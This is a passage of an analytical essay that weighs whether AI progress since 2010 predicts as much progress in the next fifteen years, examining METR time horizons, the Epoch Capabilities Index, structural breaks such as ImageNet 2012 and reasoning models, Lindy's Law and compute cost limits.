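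Defenders of the fifteen-year argument can accept all of this and reply that the largest gains were elsewhere. In a table, people have already chosen and measured the features, so a network that learns its own has less to add. Data on life outcomes may lack much of the information needed to predict them. Deep learning decisively beat the older methods on raw data such as images, speech and text. Text can change the result even in social prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models reading essays by British children born in 1958 predicted both about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment.

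The reply is right about these fields, even when the comparison uses stronger baselines. In programming, research systems of 2010 could handle small tasks such as reformatting text in a spreadsheet, but none could turn a general written request into working software. Question answering had a much stronger baseline in Watson, but IBM's researchers spent about four years building it for a single quiz format. A current language model can answer the same kind of question, translate it and write a program to check the answer.

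## Can progress since 2010 be measured on one scale?

The second premise of the fifteen-year argument is that the systems of 2025 are far ahead of those of 2010 on a meaningful scale. Such a scale is easy to find for a single task. For example, word error rates on Switchboard and accuracy on cat photos have both improved greatly. But a speech recognizer of 2010 and a coding agent of 2026 have no task in common, so comparing them requires a common unit. No benchmark provides one, because none stays informative for close to fifteen years.

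### Why benchmarks wear out

A test can't distinguish two systems if it is far too hard or far too easy for both. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

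Weak models are just as hard to tell apart when a benchmark is too difficult for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Someone with only the Tier 4 scores would conclude that AI made almost no progress in mathematics until 2025 and then nearly all of it in little more than a year.

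When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one and then need a way to connect the new scores to the old. METR rates every task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, while Epoch AI statistically combines many benchmarks.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks and 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that it completes with 50% probability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it for a later set of 228 tasks:

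1. METR writes tasks such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically making about four attempts at each. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure.
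3. Each model attempts the tasks repeatedly without help. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes.
4. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how sharply p falls each time t doubles. This is logistic regression with a single feature.

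5. At 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose α is 6 and β is 0.75. The horizon is then 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon from the same curve, which in this example is about 71 minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists measured time horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee, adds that the longest tasks are few and that their human completion times are more often guessed. METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,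 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's time-horizon measure does not extend back to 2010. The earliest model it covers is from 2019, and METR had to write a set of very short tasks to measure models released before 2023. A random forest cannot process the task instructions, so it has no time horizon.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

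The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

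Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one. Scores from other models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is, which places the old and new models on the same scale. Ho and colleagues estimated every C, D and *a* together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three scores or fewer, which would have added little overlap. The scores determine only relative positions, so the researchers used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to set the scale's zero and unit.

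Epoch publishes the index in different units, in which GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and six days later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not mean 16% more capability than a score of 150.

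A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark that uses images. The researchers also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well so far.

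The method also requires systems with scores on both old and new tests. No random forest from 2010 has a WinoGrande score, so the index cannot measure how far GPT-5 is ahead of those models.

### Steady on one scale, explosive on the other

Where the two measures overlap, they agree closely on which models are better. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability score into a time horizon in minutes:

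time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The table applies it to three well-known models.

| Model | Capability score (Ho and colleagues) | Horizon from the formula | Horizon measured by METR (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The match is close partly because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons. But the two scales differ on which advance was larger. The step from GPT-4 to o1 was almost twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 in capability score, but only about a quarter as large in working time (36 minutes against 140).

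This is because adding a fixed amount to the capability score multiplies the horizon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. By this rule, a release that beats the record by five points, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, doubles the longest horizon and so adds as many hours as all earlier AI research combined.

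METR's measurements contain a similar jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Taken at face value, that seven-hour gain was larger than all earlier gains combined. In May 2026 METR's chart caused alarm when it showed a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was close to the existing trend on the ECI.

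The choice of unit matters a great deal for the rate version of the argument. Fifteen more years at 14 ECI points a year would add 210 points. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is 42 doublings, enough to turn a one-hour horizon into more than two billion years of full-time work, a figure with no practical meaning. Measured in hours, "as much progress again" takes a single doubling, which at recent rates means a few months. The conclusion is either absurdly ambitious or nearly trivial depending on the unit, and the data don't show which unit is right.

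The surprise version avoids this problem because it requires only the ranking and a gain that is large on any reasonable scale. Both measures provide these for the years they cover. For the years before 2019, the evidence is still the separate records in speech, vision and other fields.

### Gaps and seams in the record

One could try to avoid choosing a unit by relating capability to something physical, such as training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to make roughly this kind of forecast, found that the public data could not support it, and audited the data instead. Of the 62 systems Costa selected, 43 have a training compute estimate and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. Companies have not released enough information to estimate compute for most closed models, including all those from 2026 in the selection. None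 of the 35 models with downloadable weights has a METR horizon.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR. These measurements are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so a flaw in the tasks would affect all of them. The percentages describe the systems Costa selected, not everything researchers have published.

The scale itself can also stretch when its makers revise it. METR's change from version 1.0 to version 1.1 of its suite added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, as *METR Time Horizons* explains. Costa took the seven models with horizons on both versions and fitted a line to the logarithms:

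log₂(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 · log₂(old horizon)

A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving growth rates unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a model whose horizon was twice another's on the old version has 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one, and ten doublings become about twelve. The confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the increase in doublings could be as small as 2% or as large as 39%. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 shared models under the same conditions.

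Nguyen and Fithian looked for distortion within a single version. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, shared by all models, and fitted it to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Their method predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

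The new curve is nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and o1 in the table falls in this range, so METR's chart makes that advance look larger than it was on these tasks.

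Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026) likewise found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time is much more robust than the individual horizons.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program must be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

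Naam tried to measure the gap with data that AI companies have begun to publish on how often agents succeed at tasks the companies' own staff give them. By Naam's reading, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts predicted.

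OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) supports the first claim better than the second. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. METR-style curves drawn through the middle of these two ranges give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is close to Naam's figure and nearly flat. But on the same curves, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, or 2.6-fold in seven months.

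Two ranges are too few for a precise estimate, and the 80% point lies well outside both. Still, the calculation shows that Naam's case for slow growth depends heavily on choosing 80%. Agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. At 50%, the gap between OpenAI's figure and the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra also narrows, to a factor of roughly 18.

Part of the gap may arise because the companies are estimating times for more expert workers than the ones METR timed. Naam notes that, according to METR, an expert in the relevant field could finish some of its tasks up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. If the companies' estimates assume their own experienced staff, the difference in expertise could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four unexplained.

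Success rates also depend on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Such changes could also hide progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. In its first report, in September, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

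Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which fits Naam's conclusion. It reports that some parts of the research are automated but people are still involved. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests more acceleration. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own research work. Naam objects that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed from the published report. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because agents that often fail at long tasks can still speed up research by doing many short ones.

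One of the original paper's main authors at METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote, in a list of the measure's limits published nine months after the paper. A time horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone, and it does not mean that people can safely delegate every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. The same author warned that METR's curve has too few parameters to estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one.

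The METR author still defends the growth rate over several orders of magnitude, but not the horizon of any particular model. That rate would still hold for real work if the gap between benchmarks and real work were constant. Even a 33-fold gap amounts to only about five doublings, or less than two years at the recent pace. A widening gap would make the rate wrong for real work. The company data are weak evidence of whether the gap is widening, because they cover less than a year and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports.

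METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds some less tidy tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful.

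## Steady trend or change of method?

The gain between 2010 and 2025 could have come at an even pace or mostly in one jump, and the two cases support different forecasts. The third premise of the fifteen-year argument is that it came as a continuing trend. The alternative is a structural break, which Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with breaks*, define as a permanent change in the parameters of a model. If the model is a straight line,

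P(t) = a + b·t

then its parameters are the starting level a and the yearly gain b. A break can raise a, which lifts every later value by the same amount, or change b, which makes all later progress faster or slower. One unusually good year followed by a return to the old line is not a break.

### The ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2015

Image recognition has one of the best records for testing the premise. Each year, teams in the ImageNet contest trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photos in 1,000 categories, then used them to label new photos. A program could offer five labels for each photo and was wrong only if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the organizers Russakovsky and colleagues, lists the winners' error rates up to 2014, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) adds the rate for 2015. The last three columns of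 the table show what different extrapolations would have forecast.

| Year | Winning error (%) | Line through 2010 and 2011 | Line through 2011 and 2012 | Same percentage fall as in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | | | |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 23.4 | | |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 18.6 | −2.4 | 6.6 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 16.2 | −11.8 | 4.2 |

A deep network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its error rate was 16.4% when trained only on the contest's own data, and 15.3%, the better-known figure, when trained on extra images as well. The runner-up, which used linear classifiers on hand-made features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

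A straight line through the first two results falls by 2.4 points a year and does not reach 16.4% until almost 2015. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the 2012 result three years ahead of this line. The result was four years ahead if the logarithm of the error falls steadily, and six if the reciprocal of the error rises steadily. Two contests are too few to show which of these trends was right.

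The line was also wrong about the older methods, but here it overestimated progress. It predicted an error rate of 23.4% for 2012, but the best entry with hand-made features did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The organizers had changed some of the categories, so the small difference means little, but the leading older systems had apparently stopped improving by the time the method changed.

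The switch to deep learning was also permanent. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the ImageNet competition entries and shows that the one or two that used deep learning in 2012 were far ahead of the rest. A year later, almost all entries used it. Russakovsky and colleagues likewise report that the vast majority of teams in 2013 used deep networks.

### Two ways to misread a break

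If a change of method adds a one-time gain d to the level of AI but leaves the yearly gain b unchanged, a forecast based only on data from before the change will be too low by d in every later year. The simplest fix is to restart the old line from the newest result. For ImageNet, this would have predicted error rates of 14.0% for 2013 and 11.6% for 2014, which are better than the old line's 21.0% and 18.6% but still too high.

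Data from both sides of the break produce the opposite error. Over n years that include the change, the average yearly gain is b + d/n. Projecting this average h years ahead gives a total gain of

h·(b + d/n) = h·b + d·h/n

Unless the method changes again, the true gain will be only h·b, and the forecast will be too high by d·h/n. With fifteen years of data and a fifteen-year forecast, h equals n and the excess is exactly d, because the forecaster has counted the switch to deep learning a second time.

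The ImageNet contest shows that this danger depends on the scale used. A straight line through the 2011 and 2012 error rates falls below zero by 2014, which is impossible. But someone who expected the error to keep falling by 36% a year, as it did in 2012, would have come close for the next three years. The error had fallen by 8.5% in 2011, and after 2012 it fell by 29%, 43% and 46%. On this percentage scale, the switch to deep learning began a faster rate of improvement that continued in the following years.

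Russakovsky and colleagues, who organized the contest, call 2012 a turning point but also describe a steady reduction of error every year. In percentage points, 2012 accounts for 38% of the total fall in error between 2010 and 2015. On a logarithmic scale it accounts for 22%, barely more than the 20% expected at an even pace. So 2012 looks like a break mainly in comparison with the two years before it. Nobody could have known in 2012, from the contest results alone, that the faster rate would last.

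The trend lasted partly because researchers kept changing the design of their networks. By 2015, adding layers alone had stopped improving results. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, a conventional network of 18 layers mislabels 27.9% of photos when allowed one guess for each, and one of 34 layers mislabels 28.5%. The deeper network also did worse on its own training photos, so the problem was difficulty in training rather than overfitting. Adding shortcuts that carry the input of a few layers past them and add it to their output cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0% and allowed the researchers to go on to 152 layers. The winning ImageNet entry of 2015 combined six such networks. A smooth curve of results can therefore include several changes of method, each too small to stand out.

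Breaks do not always ruin a forecast. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) cites a study in which the economists James Stock and Mark Watson found breaks in a wide range of American economic series. Building the breaks into the models hardly improved the forecasts. But the excess d·h/n grows with every year of lead time, so a break that barely affects next year's forecast can greatly affect one made fifteen years ahead.

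### The case for a steady trend

Longer records give more support to the third premise. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiles performance data on logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimization problems, and machine learning. In most of these areas, progress was fairly smooth when measured over periods of a few years. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades. A player rated 50 points higher than an opponent can expect to win about 57% of the match points. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades.

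Machine learning was the least regular of the six. The reported accuracy of programs that work out the grammar of a sentence rose from between 60% and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only 93% by 2008. These figures come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide. Grace also cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who concluded in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were levelling off between 20% and 50%. In the same year, Hinton and colleagues reported 18.5% on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations. Moore had good reason to see a plateau in the older systems, but it was limited to the method they used.

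Grace's smooth curves are therefore good evidence about ordinary improvement but weaker evidence about large changes of method. Her data end just as deep learning was spreading. It was already in use in computer vision, which was one of the exceptions to the general pattern of slow gains in accuracy.

Even the jump in vision may have had a gradual cause. Grace reproduces a 2013 email in which LeCun calls the winning method of the 2012 contest "my good old convolutional net". LeCun credits the victory to very efficient use of graphics processors, which let the Toronto team train a network in about a week on one machine and then spend eight months trying refinements. On this account, the best result jumped when computing power, which had been growing for decades, became sufficient for an old idea to overtake its rivals. A forecaster could in principle have predicted the jump, but only by tracking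 the progress of neural networks separately while they were still behind.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked for a steady trend over about five decades. They used counts of papers and patents on AI, chess ratings, two standard benchmarks, and an index of their own that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. Most of these measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates. The researchers explain this with a formula that economists use for the output of an industry:

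Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is the output of AI research, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers and A their productivity. The exponent on K, α, is set at 0.2, the share of income in the research industry that does not go to wages, rather than at the value that fitted best. Doubling the computing power multiplies output by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles every ten years, which is how fast papers and patents have grown over the whole period.

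This is impressive for a formula with almost no freedom to fit the data, but much of the continuity is in measures that a change of method would not disturb. Researchers publish papers whether they work on hand-made features or deep networks. The combined index rises when someone adds a new benchmark as well as when scores improve, so part of its growth comes from added benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk also warn that a few decades of yearly figures make a small sample. They had 12 observations for ImageNet and only nine for their language benchmark.

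Their data also contain signs of a break. The benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers, and patents have kept pace with the benchmarks since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest one possible reason, that AI research has been taking a growing share of the world's computing power. They cite an earlier finding that training compute doubled every 18 months until 2010 and every six months from then until 2022. If that is the reason, the relation between computing power and progress may have stayed the same while the growth of computing power sped up around 2010.

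### Reasoning models as a second break

If large changes of method arrive regularly, a trend that spans them is a sound basis for a forecast. Let b be the yearly gain without such changes, and let λ be the average number of changes per year, each adding d. The long-run yearly gain is then b + λ·d, and projecting it does not count a one-time gain twice. Whether this projection is justified depends on how frequent and how large the changes since 2012 have been.

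It is hard to test whether the transformer, introduced in 2017, changed the rate of progress. METR's time horizons begin with a model from 2019, and the analysis that looked for breaks in the Epoch Capabilities Index had no scores from before 2022, so neither can show what happened when the transformer replaced earlier networks.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is much better documented. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves on four measures of progress. It repeatedly fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked its forecast for the next six months, adding one observation each time. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures, namely the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and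 then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

A forecast that missed the shift to reasoning models would have been much too low. Epoch AI puts the growth of the index at 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for the best models since September 2024. That month, o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 137, while the best earlier model had 130, a gain of more than a year's growth at the old rate. Someone who started from the best non-reasoning model of that month, at 133, and added 6 points a year would have expected about 143 in June 2026, but the actual record that month was 162.

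A gradual acceleration could produce similar data. Epoch found that several smoothly accelerating curves also fit each of the three measures well. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April 2024 on Epoch's own index and October 2024 on METR's measure. The first date is five months before OpenAI released o1. With so few models near the turning point, the estimate could easily be off by that much, or something else may already have begun to speed up progress.

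Epoch's fourth measure did not show the acceleration. It is based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best, though Epoch had just one year of earlier data for this measure and could have missed a break in the trend. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress in work that is harder to check may have continued at closer to the old pace.

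Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, suggests that the speed-up may be temporary. Developers had spent very little on the new training methods at first, so they could increase that spending quickly for a while. The record on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, so the faster pace had held until then. Ten months is too short to rule out Popst's explanation, because the slowdown would come only once spending could no longer grow so fast.

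If deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models each count as a large change, there have been three in about fifteen years. Assuming such changes arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 90% confidence interval for that rate is 0.8 to 7.8 per fifteen years. If only deep learning counts, the interval is 0.05 to 4.7. The next fifteen years could easily bring no change of that size, or several.

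### When will the next change come?

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten offers an estimate that needs only the date of the last change. It applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb described earlier, to the gaps between large changes. The rule's formula follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to be any moment in the gap between two changes:

1. Let T be the years since the last change and R the unknown number of years until the next. The share of the gap that has already passed is T/(T + R).
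2. By assumption, this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
3. The next change comes within r years if the share is at least T/(T + r). The probability of that is 1 − T/(T + r), which equals r/(T + r).

The chance reaches 25% when r equals T/3 and 50% when r equals T. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer, so the chance of another change as large within three years is 25%. The table gives the same figures for deep learning and other starting points, along with the chance of a comparable change in the fifteen years from 2026.

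| Last change | Years since (T) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 20% |
| Deep learning, dated to 2006 | 20 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 43% |
| Deep learning, dated to 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48% |
| Deep learning, dated to 2012 | 14 | 4.7 years | 14 years | 52% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 63% |
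| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 88% |

Historians of the field could defend any of the three dates for deep learning. In 2006 Hinton published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and in 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet competition. The choice of date moves the 25% point by only two years, while the choice of what counts as a comparable change moves it from eight months to twenty years.

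The formula also gives a very wide range even when the starting point is fixed. If deep learning is dated to 2010, there is a 10% chance of another such change within two years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 144 years. Alexander's figure of about five years is toward the near end of this range, and the formula does little to limit how long the change could take.

Alexander considers the rule too cautious. Later discoveries may be harder to make, but the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems are beginning to add to the research workforce. Alexander therefore treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a view about what drives discovery as well as on the dates.

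The choice of landmarks also affects how much progress appears to accelerate. Alexander's list runs from neural networks in the 1950s and multilayer ones in 1967 to deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The gaps after 1967 are 43, seven, five and two years. The first is so long partly because the list leaves out backpropagation and the convolutional network, which researchers developed in that period and the 2012 winner used. People remember recent steps in more detail, and they choose older ones that led to what works today. Someone who drew up the list in 2005 would probably have included hidden Markov models and support vector machines, and might have left out neural networks after 1990.

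Karl Popper's argument against predicting history goes further, because it would apply even to a perfect list. As You On AI Encyclopedia's *Historicism* summarizes it, nobody can predict history because it depends on the growth of knowledge, which is unpredictable for the reason Deutsch gives. *AGI isn't close*, an essay written for a forecasting prize, draws on Popper and Deutsch to argue that fears about artificial general intelligence rest on prophecy.

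Popper's argument, like Deutsch's version, rules out describing a future discovery but not estimating how often discoveries occur. Nobody in 2013 could have described the shortcut connections in the network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, but it would have been sensible to expect some further improvement in network design, because small improvements were arriving every year. Changes as large as deep learning have been too rare for their past frequency to be much of a guide, so a forecaster who wants a better estimate has to judge particular ideas that nobody has had yet. The argument is therefore strongest against predicted dates for the next large change, and much weaker against forecasts of steady improvement within the present method.

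### Would a new method continue the old trend?

Some critics of language models think a large change is necessary. Marcus answers "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Alexander. By Alexander's account, Marcus expects the first artificial general intelligence to combine deep learning with something else, while LeCun thinks it may come from deep learning but not from language models. Both positions imply that the present trend will run out before it produces artificial general intelligence. They differ on how far back researchers will have to go and so, by Lindy's Law, on how long the wait is likely to be. If LeCun is right, a change about as large as the transformer would be enough.

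Alexander replies that a new method would continue the trend at the same rate. Companies have no reason to risk their money on an alternative while making language models larger keeps improving them. If the improvement stops, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try methods that researchers have already proposed. A new method could also spread faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and they now have the computing power to train a new kind of model at full size immediately.

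In the two best-documented cases, progress sped up when the method changed. The yearly percentage fall in ImageNet errors was three to five times as large after 2012 as in 2011, and the Epoch index grew more than twice as fast with reasoning models. Both changes also began with a jump. This suggests that Alexander's forecast may be too low, but the evidence is biased, because people notice a change of method when it brings a large improvement and tend to overlook periods in which nobody found a better method.

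Neural networks went through one of those periods. Researchers already had them in the 1990s, when most of the field gave up on them, but they needed well over a decade more of growth in data and computing power before they overtook other methods. Alexander's few months are plausible for an idea that works with today's hardware and data. An equally correct idea that needs much faster computers, or data that nobody has collected, might have to wait as long as neural networks did.

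## Will the causes of past progress continue?

Deep learning has progressed through more training compute and better algorithms, and the two gains multiply. With ten times the compute and an algorithm that needs a third as many operations for the same result, researchers can match a model that would previously have taken thirty times the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an analysis of hundreds of language models, which found that over about ten years compute grew by seven powers of ten and better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a little over four more. Compute therefore accounted for about 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

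The fourth premise of the fifteen-year argument is that the causes of the trend will continue. For that to happen, companies must keep finding more money, chips, electricity, training data and research effort, and any of these could run short first.

### Computing power and what it costs

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010, close to the 18 months that Douglas and Verstyuk cite, and about every six months afterwards. Growth therefore rose from about 1.6-fold a year to fourfold. In early 2025, Todd also estimated fourfold growth. GPT-3 was trained with 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives about 10²⁷ in 2026, which is roughly what outsiders guess for Claude Mythos.

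Training compute equals the money spent multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Before 2010, falling chip prices could account for nearly all of the growth, so researchers could keep up with the trend on a flat budget. To sustain fourfold annual growth, budgets must grow 2.5-fold (4/1.6) every year, even if the number of operations per dollar keeps growing at the old rate of 1.6-fold a year.

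No budget can outgrow the world economy for long. Let C be the cost of the largest training run today, k the factor by which that cost grows each year, W world output and g the factor by which output grows. One run then reaches a share s of world output after n years, where

n = ln(s·W / C) / ln(k / g)

Suppose the largest run of 2026 costs $1 billion, and world output is $110 trillion and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The table shows the year in which the cost of a single run would reach each share of world output.

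| Yearly growth in cost | 1% of world output | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2046 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 2-fold | 2037 | 2040 | 2044 |
| 2.5-fold | 2034 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 3-fold | 2033 | 2035 | 2037 |

At 2.5-fold growth a year, one training run in 2039 would cost as much as everything the world produces that year, so the trend cannot last fifteen years in its present form. The starting cost has little effect on these dates. If the 2026 run costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, every date in that row is less than three years later.

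A limit on spending would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. If companies' spending levels off at 1% of world output in 2034, compute can still grow about 1.7-fold a year as the economy expands and chips get cheaper. Compute would then multiply by about 2.5 million (6.4 orders of magnitude) between 2026 and 2041, compared with a billion (nine orders of magnitude) if fourfold annual growth continued throughout.

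### Gains that could happen only once

Some of the growth since 2010 came from changes that can't be repeated. One was the field's move to graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple operations in parallel. Chip makers then gained more speed by storing each number in fewer bits, going from 32 to 16, then 8 and sometimes 4. Each halving can roughly double the speed, but only two more are possible after 4 bits, because the second leaves a single bit.

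The rise in budgets is the clearest case. The Toronto team trained its 2012 network on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. A $1 billion training run costs a million times as much as those cards. Budgets could grow this much because university researchers had been working with very little money, which companies could multiply many times over before anyone outside the industry noticed the expense. Another millionfold increase would bring the cost to $1,000 trillion, about nine times the world's current annual output.

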